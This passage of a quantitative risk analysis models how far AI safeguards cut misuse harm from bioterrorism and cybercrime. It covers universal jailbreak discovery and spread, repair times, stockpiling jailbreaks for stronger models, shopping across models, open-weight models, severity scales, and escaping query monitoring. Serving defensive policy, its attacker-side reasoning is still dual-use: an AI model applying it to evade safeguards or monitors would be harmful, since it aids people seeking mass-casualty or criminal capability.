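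His 90% intervals are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. The central estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 a year (interval 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (interval 1,200 to 305,000). These central estimates are medians from the simulations, whereas expected harm is a mean. If the simulated values are roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean with AI would be about four times the median, or above 50,000 deaths a year.

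Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. The experts alone estimated 0.2% without AI and 0.6% with it, a threefold increase compared with Righetti's sevenfold one. They thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, while he estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The reviewers read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, which makes their agreement with him on the overall scale less reassuring.

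Righetti uses the same chance of an epidemic and the same death toll for all three groups, but the median expert and the median forecaster both thought the chance of an epidemic would differ between groups. If more skilled attackers also cause more deaths per success, averages understate the risk even more. AI could raise the death toll too. In a scenario where AI also helps find more dangerous viruses, the yearly risk rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

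### Added risk and total risk

Righetti's 1.05% assumes no mitigations, so it corresponds to J = 100%. If safeguards give every attacker the same J, and those who fail to get help are left with their original chances, the yearly risk is

0.15% + J × (1.05% − 0.15%)

This combination of J with his totals is not in Righetti's report. It gives:

| J | Added risk a year | Total risk a year | Expected deaths a year |
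|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90% | 1.05% | 14,000 |
| 20% | 0.18% | 0.33% | 4,400 |
| 10% | 0.09% | 0.24% | 3,200 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.15% | 2,000 |

Cutting J from 20% to 10% prevents 1,200 deaths a year, which is half the added risk but only 27% of the total risk. Added risk is still the right measure for comparing safeguards, but someone planning hospital capacity or vaccine stocks needs the total.

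The 27% reduction depends on how many times AI multiplies the risk. The same cut in J lowers total risk by 25% with the reviewers' overall medians and by 14% with the experts' medians. The added risk halves in every case, and would still halve if every estimate of motivation or deaths were ten times too high, because those factors scale the risk equally before and after the cut. A developer can therefore estimate the proportional effect of lowering J much more accurately than the number of lives it saves.

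The calculation becomes less favourable if better-trained attackers are also better at getting help. Suppose J is 90% for the PhDs, 10% for the graduates and 2% for everyone else. With the central values from the group table, safeguards then leave about 18% of the added risk there would be without them, which is close to the 20% case. But the PhDs now account for 60% of the remaining added risk, compared with 12% without safeguards. Halving p under equal odds removes only 34% of the added risk and lowers the total by 18%.

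The effect of safeguards also depends on whether people attack because of the help the model would actually give them or because of what they have heard about it. The formula above scales both effects of AI by J, so the number of extra people who try falls as safeguards improve. If news reports alone double the number of graduates and others who try, safeguards can deny them the help but not stop them from trying. Cutting J from 20% to 10% then removes 41% of the added risk. Even at J = 0, the total would be 0.20% a year instead of 0.16%, because some of the people drawn by the publicity would succeed without the model.

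## When one jailbreak or one attack is enough

People who say that one success is enough may mean that one person's jailbreak can serve every attacker, that one completed attack would be a catastrophe, or that one attack could do more damage than all the others combined. They often conclude that a safeguard must be perfect to be worth having. The first meaning comes closest to supporting that conclusion, because when many people search for a jailbreak, it can be almost certain that someone will find one, even when p is tiny.

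### One discovery, many users

The formula for J assumes that each attacker searches alone. But anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online, and readers of the post don't have to search at all. Let p_u be the probability that a single attempt finds a universal jailbreak. If M people make n independent attempts each, the probability that at least one of them finds one is

1 − (1 − p_u)^(Mn)

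The searchers include hobbyists and security researchers who don't want to harm anyone, so their number, M, can be far larger than the number of attackers, A. Clymer and colleagues give this as a reason safeguards can weaken after release. People who would never attempt an attack may find and share the jailbreak that a novice attacker then uses.

Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's older classifiers, which gives a p_u of about one in 174,000. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 0.06% chance of finding one. If 10,000 people make 100 attempts each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 99.7%, and halving p_u lowers it only to 94%. Most of those people would be less skilled than the red-teamers, but a popular chatbot may attract far more than 10,000 attackers.

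A test in which no attack succeeds is weak evidence about what a large number of attackers could find. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release, describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Of the 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random, 18 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so someone combining techniques at random would have a 50% chance of finding one within about 38 tries. None of the 1,500 attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

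By the rule for clean tests, p_u could still be as high as 0.2% after 1,500 failures. At that rate, one attacker who tries ten such attacks has at most a 2% chance of a discovery, but 1,000 people who try ten each could average 20 discoveries. The true p_u may be much lower, and attacks built from the same public techniques are hardly independent. Still, this test can reassure a developer about a lone attacker without ruling out a discovery by the public.

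### Spread and repair

Once a universal jailbreak is public, J stays close to 1 for every attacker who learns of it until the developer repairs the safeguard. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, therefore proposes "diffusion" as one of four measures of a jailbreak's severity. Diffusion is lowest when a single sophisticated team has the jailbreak. It is higher when semi-capable groups share methods, higher still when the technique is published, and highest when there is a published prompt that anyone can copy.

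How much halving p_u helps depends on how long repairs last. If a repair holds for the rest of the model's life and discovery is almost certain, there will be one period of exposure whether or not the developer halves p_u, but halving the repair time halves the length of that period.

Now suppose searchers always find another jailbreak. If they take F weeks on average to find one and the developer takes R weeks to repair it, the model is vulnerable for a fraction R/(F + R) of the time. With F = 12 and R = 4, that is 25%. Halving p_u doubles F and lowers the fraction to 14%, as does halving R. With F = 1 and R = 4, either change lowers it only from 80% to 67%. Because halving p_u and halving repair time have the same effect here, faster repair is clearly the better choice only when repairs last.

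Fast repair matters more when knowledge of a jailbreak spreads. If one attacker knows of a jailbreak at first and the number doubles every week, four know after two weeks and 16 after four, so repairing it in two weeks instead of four cuts the number who ever get access by three quarters. Halving p_u makes such incidents rarer without reducing the harm from each one.

Fixing a jailbreak quickly does much less against attackers who save the model's answers. In the running example, 50 attackers a year begin a campaign. If each campaign lasts six months, a jailbreak that works for one month overlaps with about 29 campaigns. Suppose half of those attackers learn of the jailbreak.

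| Jailbreak works for | Added harm if attackers can collect every answer at once | Added harm if help counts only while the jailbreak works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1.46 billion | $210 million |
| 1 week | $1.30 billion | $50 million |

In the last column, each attacker's uplift is proportional to the share of the campaign during which the jailbreak works. Repairing the safeguard four times as fast prevents about three quarters of the harm in one case and 11% in the other. Limiting how much an account can ask in a day therefore makes fast repair more valuable.

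Developers treat fast responses to jailbreaks as a safeguard. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stricter deployment standard lists "Rapid Response" alongside classifiers and access controls. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper makes daily fixes and also buys jailbreaks on the black market when their price falls to what a novice might pay. These measures depend on the developer finding out that the jailbreak exists.

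### The three-month simulation

Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case to find out how quickly a developer has to respond to a jailbreak. In each run, novices begin campaigns at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely. Over many runs, the simulation records how often campaigns succeed before and after that moment.

Risk had levelled off before the jailbreak appeared. It then climbed to a higher level, crossing the developer's risk threshold after three months. The hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model within one month, so it would act in time. The three-month figure comes from example inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary.

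Risk rises slowly because an attacker with a jailbreak still has weeks or months of work to do. The time this gives the developer to respond depends on the threshold. Suppose that in the running example the added harm rises steadily from $50 million a year to $5 billion a year over the 12 months after a jailbreak appears. It crosses a threshold of $1 billion after 2.3 months, but a threshold of $300 million after only 18 days, which is too soon if the developer needs a month to respond.

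One of the simulation's three assumptions is that once the model's safeguards fail, it behaves as if it had none. If anything, this overstates the risk.

Another assumption is that an attacker's speed of progress depends only on the current chance of success and the model in use at the time. The simulation can therefore handle someone who is halfway through a campaign when the jailbreak appears. But progress also slows as soon as the developer repairs the safeguards, even if the attacker has already saved a hundred answers. The simulation would thus overstate the effect of a late repair on attackers who stockpile answers.

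The last assumption is that the jailbreak does not change how many campaigns begin or when. A widely reported jailbreak might well tempt more people to try. If it doubled the number of attackers, so that harm rose towards $10 billion a year over the same 12 months, harm would reach the $1 billion threshold in about five weeks instead of ten.

The response also takes longer than a month if the developer does not notice the problem immediately. In the main safety case, the month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, although according to a footnote the month includes the time needed to notice it. If the month begins at identification, the developer has two months to discover the jailbreak and still respond in time.

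This approach does not work for fast attacks. If a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, risk reaches its new level almost immediately. In the example, a month at the full rate adds about $410 million of expected harm, compared with $17 million during the first month of the slow rise. Clymer and colleagues say that one month is too slow for such attacks and leave them as an open question. A developer worried about them has to prevent the jailbreak or limit what one account can do, because it cannot count on repairing the safeguard in time.

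The last resort of restricting access has already been used. In June 2026, within days of the release of Claude Fable 5, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke it. According to CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then cut off public access, which reduced J for the product to zero but also ended all legitimate use.

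### Jailbreaks that nobody shares

An attacker with a good jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret, because use makes it easier for the developer to discover. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, models the choice between using it now and saving it for a more capable model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life in months and τ the number of months in which model capability doubles. The jailbreak still works after t months with probability 2^(−t/h). The post assumes that each doubling of capability adds one more unit of value to the attacker, so the expected value of waiting t months is

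2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

t = h/ln 2 − τ

or zero if this is negative. The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from estimates by the research organisation METR of how fast the length of the tasks that AI models can complete is growing. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year is then worth holding for 13 months, while one with a half-life of three months is worth using now.

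If attackers reason this way, the jailbreaks seen in public are weaker than the ones in reserve, and a developer who infers J from observed misuse will underestimate it for future models. Faster repair shortens the half-life and removes the reason to wait, but it also leads attackers to use more jailbreaks early, on weaker models. In the model, a jailbreak is used only once, at one moment. A terrorist may not wait a year for a better return. The post gives no direct evidence of stockpiling, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do it.

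### The chance of at least one attack

The claim that one completed attack would be a catastrophe concerns D, the harm per success, and not the jailbreak. In the notation of the four-factor product, the expected number of additional completed attacks in a year is

λ = A × J × s

If attackers succeed or fail independently, and each has only a small chance of success, the probability of at least one such attack is 1 − e^(−λ). This is the same curve as for repeated attempts by one attacker, applied to all attackers together. Reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the probability, from 1.0% to 0.5%, but reducing λ from 3 to 1.5 lowers it only from 95% to 78%.

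However large D is, the risk stops being roughly proportional to J only when catastrophes are likely every year. In the running example, λ is 0.005 when J is 1%, and it cannot exceed 0.5 even if every attacker gets help. Righetti estimates the added yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.9% with no safeguards. When the risk is this low, a developer who halves J prevents about half of it.

Halving λ from 3 to 1.5 still halves the expected harm if every attack does the same damage. With D at $10 billion, it falls from $30 billion to $15 billion a year. The smaller reduction, from 95% to 78% in the chance of at least one attack, applies only when a second attack would add no harm. The clearest case would be an attack that ended civilisation. The smaller reduction would also roughly apply if the first attack led governments to shut the models down.

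Small yearly risks accumulate over time. A 1% risk each year gives a 39% chance of at least one attack in 50 years, and a 0.5% risk gives 22%. Over 200 years, the chances are 87% and 63%. The safeguard still halves the expected number of attacks in any period, and it doubles the time until an attack becomes more likely than not, from 69 years to 138.

That delay is most useful if the danger is temporary. Suppose better vaccines and monitoring cut the yearly risk by 5% every year, starting from 1%. The risks add up to an expected 0.2 attacks over all future time, and the chance of ever suffering one is 18%. Halving each year's risk lowers that chance to 9.5%, close to half.

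The forecasts in Clauset and Woodard's *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013) show both parts of the curve. They estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021. One of their models gave a 94% chance if there were 10,000 deadly terrorist attacks of any size a year, 46% if there were 2,000, and 12% if there were 400. The first fivefold reduction in attacks halves the probability, and the second cuts it almost fourfold.

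A safeguard that would almost certainly stop one attacker can also fail when there are many. In January 2024, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* considered an attacker who needs 100 answers from a model with automated monitoring. If the monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each harmful query, it still catches the attacker before the hundredth query 99.4% of the time. The post raises the objection that with more than 200 attackers, "one will get lucky". With 200 attackers, an average of 1.2 escape detection, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%.

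An attacker who escapes the monitoring may still fail to complete an attack. At an uplift of 1%, those 1.2 attackers add 0.012 attacks. A small improvement in monitoring also weakens the objection, because its effect compounds over 100 queries. If the monitoring catches 10% of queries instead of 5%, the chance that at least one of the 200 escapes falls from 70% to 0.5%. In the post's own response to the objection, the developer shuts down access to the biology model or makes the monitoring much more reliable if more than three investigations into suspected bioweapon projects are open at once.

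A shared jailbreak makes attackers' successes depend on one another, which changes these probabilities but not the expected harm, as long as harm per attack stays the same. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, with an uplift of 1% and an average J of 10%. If each attacker's access is independent, λ is 1 every year, and at least one additional attack occurs in 63% of years. If instead a universal jailbreak reaches everyone in one year out of ten, about ten additional attacks occur in that year and none in the other nine, so the average is still one a year. But hospitals and governments would have to cope with ten attacks at once, so harm per attack would probably rise.

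### When the largest attack dominates

So far, D has stood for the average damage. When harm has a heavy tail, meaning very large events are much more common than under a bell curve, a few events can account for most of that average.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. Above some smallest size x_min, the share of attacks that kill more than x people is

(x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

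The exponent α determines how fast large attacks become rare. At α = 2.4, an attack ten times as large is 25 times as rare, so attacks that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people contribute 40% as many expected deaths as attacks that kill between 100 and 1,000. Each larger tenfold band contributes less, so total expected deaths are finite. At α = 2, an attack ten times as large is ten times as rare, every band contributes the same amount, and the total grows without limit as larger bands are added. Below 2, larger bands contribute more than smaller ones.

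When α is above 2, the average attack size is x_min × (α − 1)/(α − 2). When α is 2 or below, the average is infinite unless attack size has a cap, such as the world's population. The table gives the average as a multiple of the smallest attack, under two caps.

| α | Each tenfold band contributes, relative to the one below | Average, cap at 3,000 times the smallest | Average, cap at 8 billion times the smallest |
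|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4 times as much | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 2.0 | the same | 8 | 23 |
| 1.93 | 1.2 times as much | 10 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as much | 55 | 89,000 |

At 1.5, the cap decides everything. Somebody has to choose it, and past attacks cannot tell them what to choose.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of the mathematics, explains what an infinite average means in practice. The attacks on record have a finite average, but another record of the same length might give a very different one. The review puts the exponent for the intensity of wars at 1.80, well inside the range where the average is infinite.

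Clauset and Woodard analyzed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. A power law with exponent α = 2.4 fitted the attacks that killed at least ten people. At that exponent, the deadliest 1% of those attacks should account for about 27% of the deaths, and the deadliest 10% for about half.

They then asked whether the September 2001 attack was a freak event. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people in their data, and the next largest attack killed about 500. They removed the New York attack, fitted curves to the rest, and calculated the chance that 40 years of such attacks would include one at least as large. The fitted power law gave each attack a 0.0027% chance of reaching that size. The expected number of attacks that large among 13,274 is therefore 0.36, which gives a 30% chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.36)). Other curves that fitted about as well gave 11% and 19%, and a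 version that also estimated where the power law begins gave 35%. An analyst in 2000 who treated the largest attack so far as the worst case would have badly underestimated a risk that was already substantial.

For international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, they found an exponent of 1.93. That is just below 2, so the average is undefined without a cap. As the table suggests, because the exponent is so close to 2, the average depends less on the cap than "undefined" implies. Raising the cap from 3,000 deaths to the entire human population multiplies the average by about five. But the data contain no attacks near the upper end of that range, and the two curves that fit known attacks equally well diverge increasingly for larger ones.

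These exponents are also a doubtful guide to AI misuse. Clauset and Woodard assume that attacks are independent draws from a process that does not change over time, and they concede that this assumption cannot hold over very long periods. Most of the attacks in their data involved explosives or guns, which cannot spread from person to person as some pathogens can. Biological attacks were rare at every size.

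If halving the success rate halves the number of attacks, expected harm also halves, even with a heavy tail, as long as D has a finite average and the safeguard stops large and small attacks equally often. Typical total harm can fall by more than half, because the largest of N attacks grows roughly as N^(1/(α − 1)). At α = 1.5, halving the number of attacks cuts the typical largest attack to a quarter, and the typical total falls by a similar factor because the largest attack makes up most of it.

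The main difficulty is estimating D. In the running example, a D of $10 billion could mean that every attack costs $10 billion, or that 99% of attacks cost $1 billion and 1% cost $900 billion. An analyst who studied 20 attacks in the second case would most likely see only the small ones and underestimate D tenfold. The appendix to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) warns more generally that the average does not represent a power law and that events far larger than the average are relatively common. In the second case, preventing only the largest attacks would remove 90% of the harm but barely change the number of successful jailbreaks.

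### Bioterrorism and mass cybercrime

The Redwood Research post treats bioterrorism and cybercrime as different problems because harm accumulates differently. It assumes that a small team without top expertise needs hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers to build a biological weapon, and that one such success could be unacceptable. For cybercrime, thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model does harm mostly by making their labour cheaper. The post suggests that to keep damage below $100 million, it might be enough to let no more than 100,000 harmful queries through, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query.

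This difference changes what halving p does. A would-be bioterrorist who has the needed help gains little from getting it again, so J saturates. A criminal who has extorted one company can move on to the next, and each further success adds harm. Harm is then proportional to np, the average number of successes, and not to 1 − e^(−np). At ten successes per attacker, halving p barely changes J for the bioterrorist but halves the cybercriminal's output. (A criminal who simply repeats every refused request until it works loses time instead, and the harm falls only if that time was worth something.)

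Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put numbers on the cybercrime case. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attacks, the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm without AI. They estimate that a publicly accessible model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, about 73% of it from phishing, fraudulent business emails and ordinary malware. To bring the total down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. In their calculation, each further halving of exposure also halves the remaining additional harm.

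Their figures show how such a calculation works but little about the true level of harm. The authors assumed all the inputs and adjusted the mix of attacks to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime. They acknowledge that the dominance of small attacks is therefore a modelling choice and not a finding. They also leave out AI's help to defenders, which they think is greatest against small attacks. If defensive AI cancelled all the harm from small attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

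Anterola and colleagues set up the same multiplication for biology but assign no value to the frequency of attacks or the deaths per attack, because they consider the evidence too thin. Phishing attacks are so numerous that an error of a few per cent in their yearly number hardly matters. A biological attack may happen once in a century or never, so there is no comparable record to check an estimate against.

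The contrast between hacking and bioterrorism is less sharp than it was when the Redwood Research post appeared. The post's argument about cheap labour applied to models that were not "massively superhuman" at hacking. Anterola and colleagues report that no model before 2026 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six of ten. A single cyberattack on a power grid or a hospital network would belong with bioterrorism in an expected-harm calculation. For bioterrorism, the post includes a case in which an attacker needs only one to 30 very good answers. If ten are enough, monitoring that catches 5% of queries stops only 40% of attackers. According to the post, so few answers are unlikely to help much, but this might be a crux.

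### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic called the Fable 5 jailbreak narrow, but the government took it far more seriously. After that dispute, Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates individual jailbreaks from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on the scale with Anthropic (Quartz, 2026).

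The scale adds scores on four axes. The last column below matches each axis to the factors of the expected-harm product, a mapping Anthropic does not make itself.

| Axis | What it measures | Closest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Uplift, s |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | J for a campaign with many steps, and the number of attacks |
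| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | The share of attackers who can use it |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | The share of attackers who learn of it |

Adding these scores works like multiplying the factors because the scores act as their logarithms. For example, if each point stands for a threefold increase, a score of 2 means 9 times the harm and a score of 3 means 27 times. Their sum, 5, means 243 times, which is 9 × 27.

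A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores, because adding scores cannot reproduce the effect of multiplying by zero. A 0 on any other axis means only that the factor is small. For example, a jailbreak that works on a single software vulnerability scores 0 for breadth but can still be dangerous.

Anthropic's examples include Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak with the same output would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner now detects the vulnerability. A jailbreak's discoverability score can instead rise over time, from zero while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential to the maximum once someone publishes it.

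The sum sets a minimum rating. Reviewers can raise it, for example when one output is dangerous enough on its own or when no repair is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. Repair time therefore affects the rating only through reviewers' judgement, although it can determine how much harm a shared jailbreak does. Equal weights are another simplification, because one point of capability gain may not multiply harm by the same amount as one point of discoverability. Anthropic presents no data that would settle the weights.

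The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar scale for the whole industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum scores four components from 0 to 3 and groups them into severity and likelihood before adding them up. Capability gain again limits the rating. The Forum is collecting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system in the meantime. A rating on either scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but neither scale includes the number of attackers, so converting a rating into expected deaths or dollars requires a separate estimate of A.

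## Attackers who can switch to another model

In the calculations so far, attackers could get help from only one model. In practice, if one chatbot refuses, they can try another, so the harm a safeguard prevents also depends on how much help they can get from other models.

Suppose two models would give an attacker the same uplift, but the access probability, J, is 2% on the strict model and 60% on the lax one. If all 50 attackers in the running example go straight to the lax model, the added expected harm is $3 billion a year, and halving J on the strict model would not reduce it.

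Attackers who try both do slightly better. If they try m models in turn and the results are independent,

J = 1 − (1 − J₁)(1 − J₂) … (1 − Jₘ)

For these two models together, J is 60.8% and the harm is $3.04 billion a year. Halving J on the strict model lowers the combined J to 60.4% and prevents $20 million of harm a year. Its developer, looking only at its own product, would have expected to prevent $50 million, but 60% of the attackers whom the improvement stops get help from the lax model instead. Halving J on the lax model prevents nearly $1.5 billion a year.

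The results are probably not independent, since a person who can jailbreak the strict model can most likely jailbreak the lax one too. If that is true of everyone, the overall J is exactly 60%, and improving the strict model prevents nothing. Some attackers may not be able to switch, perhaps because they don't know about the lax model or can't get an account. For them, J is the strict model's own jailbreak rate, so improving its safeguards still reduces the risk.

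Attackers are much less likely to get help if all developers lower J than if only one does. With ten equally useful models at a J of 5% each, attackers who try them all have a 40% chance of getting help. If one developer halves its J, that chance falls to 39%, but if all ten do, it falls to 22%. This supports a minimum standard across the industry, which FAR.AI proposes in *AI Security Leaderboard* partly because attackers could "shop around" for a model that will help them.

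### When the easier model is less useful

The models attackers can get into most easily may not be the ones that would help them most. Let the strict model's uplift be s₁ = 1% and the lax model's s₂ = 0.2%. An attacker who tries the strict model first and falls back on the lax one gains, on average,

J₁s₁ + (1 − J₁)J₂s₂

With J₁ at 2% and J₂ at 60%, this is 0.138%, and the added harm is $688 million a year. Halving J₁ now prevents $44 million, close to the $50 million the developer would have expected. If the strict model had no safeguards, every attacker would use it and the harm would be $5 billion. Its safeguards therefore prevent about $4.3 billion a year, even though most attackers can get help elsewhere.

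An attacker can also divide a project between models. The earlier campaign needs ten answers and allows one attempt at each, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, so the chance of getting all ten from one model is 0.1%. If the lax model can supply eight of them, the attacker needs only two from the strict model, and the probability rises to 25%. However, those two are likely to be the hardest. If attempts at them work only 10% of the time, the probability is 1%, still ten times the original 0.1%.

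### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the average cost to an attacker of finding one universal jailbreak for each of four flagship models. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could give only a lower bound for each.

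The estimate is roughly the price of a query, times the number of candidate jailbreaks the attacker tries before one works, times the number of queries it takes to test a candidate. It assumes the attacker has FAR.AI's own software. FAR.AI says that for anyone else the figures are useful for comparing models but are not actual prices.

If no candidate works, the formula gives an infinite cost, which a limited test cannot justify. FAR.AI instead applies the rule for tests with no successes, which after 1,000 failures still allows a success rate of up to 0.3%. That rate gives a lower bound on the cost, which FAR.AI puts at $14,200 with 95% confidence. The true cost could be far higher, and this method may be unable to find a universal jailbreak however much an attacker spends. A longer search that also found nothing would raise the bound even if the safeguards stayed the same.

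The $14,200 figure is a lower bound only for attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. An attacker with a better method might pay much less, and one who copies a published jailbreak pays nothing.

FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, so the $58 figure is not evidence that Grok 4.5 offers a cheap route to help with a biological weapon. But the automated evaluator missed 20 of 60 harmful biology answers in a check against human labels. If it missed a third of the harmful answers to a jailbreak that always worked, that jailbreak would score only 67%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The miss rate must be lower for some jailbreaks, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but it may still have missed some for the newer models.

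An attacker who would be satisfied with any of the four models can choose the cheapest one to jailbreak, which costs $58. Raising the cost of jailbreaking the most secure model from $14,200 to $142,000 would not affect this attacker. Even $14,200 is not much compared with the cost of a year of a skilled person's work, so some attackers who need the best model would presumably pay it.

### Open-weight models

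Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so J is close to 100% for an attacker with the necessary hardware and skill. A closed model's safeguards can then prevent only the uplift it offers beyond the best open model. The table uses the running example, in which J is 2% on a closed model whose uplift is 1%.

| Uplift from the open model | Total added harm a year | Prevented by the closed model's safeguards | Further prevented by halving J to 1% |
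|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.1 billion | $4.9 billion | $50 million |
| 0.2% | $1.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $40 million |
| 0.5% | $2.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $25 million |
| 0.9% | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 million |
| 1% | $5.0 billion | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the closed model adds no harm because the open model already provides the same help. If two developers released equally capable open models, each could correctly claim that its release added nothing, even though together they added $5 billion a year. A developer deciding whether to release a model can correctly treat other companies' models as part of the baseline risk, but a regulator who accepted every such claim would miss all of the harm.

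Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

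The newest cyber figure is at the upper end of that range. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

The lag depends heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing ways to exploit them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American government test found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far behind the leading US models. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to. If so, an average lag of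 four months on public benchmarks could be nearly eight. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so the lag for biological weapons could be different.

An open model that trails the frontier can still be useful to attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Open models may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, versus about $85 with the closed models in its comparison. Attackers have also begun to use open tools. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, although such agents can also run on closed models.

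### What a lead of a few months is worth

If an open model will match today's closed model in a few months, the safeguards on the closed model prevent harm only until then. A rough estimate of their benefit is

benefit = harm avoided per month × months of lead

Suppose the best open model now gives an uplift of 0.2%. The safeguards then prevent $3.9 billion in expected harm a year, or about $330 million a month. That adds up to $1.3 billion over a four-month lead and $2.3 billion over a seven-month lead. Cutting J from 2% to 1% prevents another $3.3 million a month, or $13 million over four months and $23 million over seven.

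The simple product treats the open model's uplift as constant until that model catches up. If the uplift instead rises steadily from 0.2% to 1%, the average gap and the benefit are both half as large. The simple product is closer to the truth if a model's help becomes useful only once the model passes some threshold of ability.

The product is also correct only if attackers whom the safeguards stop then give up. If they wait and start again when the open model appears, the safeguards have only delayed the harm. Waiting matters little to an attacker whose plans would take years anyway.

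A delay can still prevent harm permanently if people use the time to prepare. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. In the running example, if four months of preparation reduced the harm from all later attacks by 5%, it would prevent up to $250 million in harm a year for as long as the improvement lasted, in addition to the harm avoided during the lag itself.

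The estimate applies to one model. A developer that keeps releasing better models renews its lead each time, so the safeguards on its newest model can keep preventing harm for years. But the open models that attackers can use without restriction also improve, so total harm can rise even if every closed model has excellent safeguards.

### The objection that adversaries adapt

Attackers who switch models or wait for a better one are responding to the safeguards. Researchers in terrorism risk argued years ago that this makes the usual multiplication unreliable. The US Department of Homeland Security had long used the formula

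Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The four-factor product has the same form, with A as the threat, J × s as the vulnerability that the model adds, and D as the consequence.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations among its factors, such as the one between skill at jailbreaking and skill at biology discussed earlier. A more detailed breakdown of attackers can correct for this. More fundamentally, Cox argues that assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents, instead of modelling how they pursue their goals, can give ambiguous or mistaken estimates.

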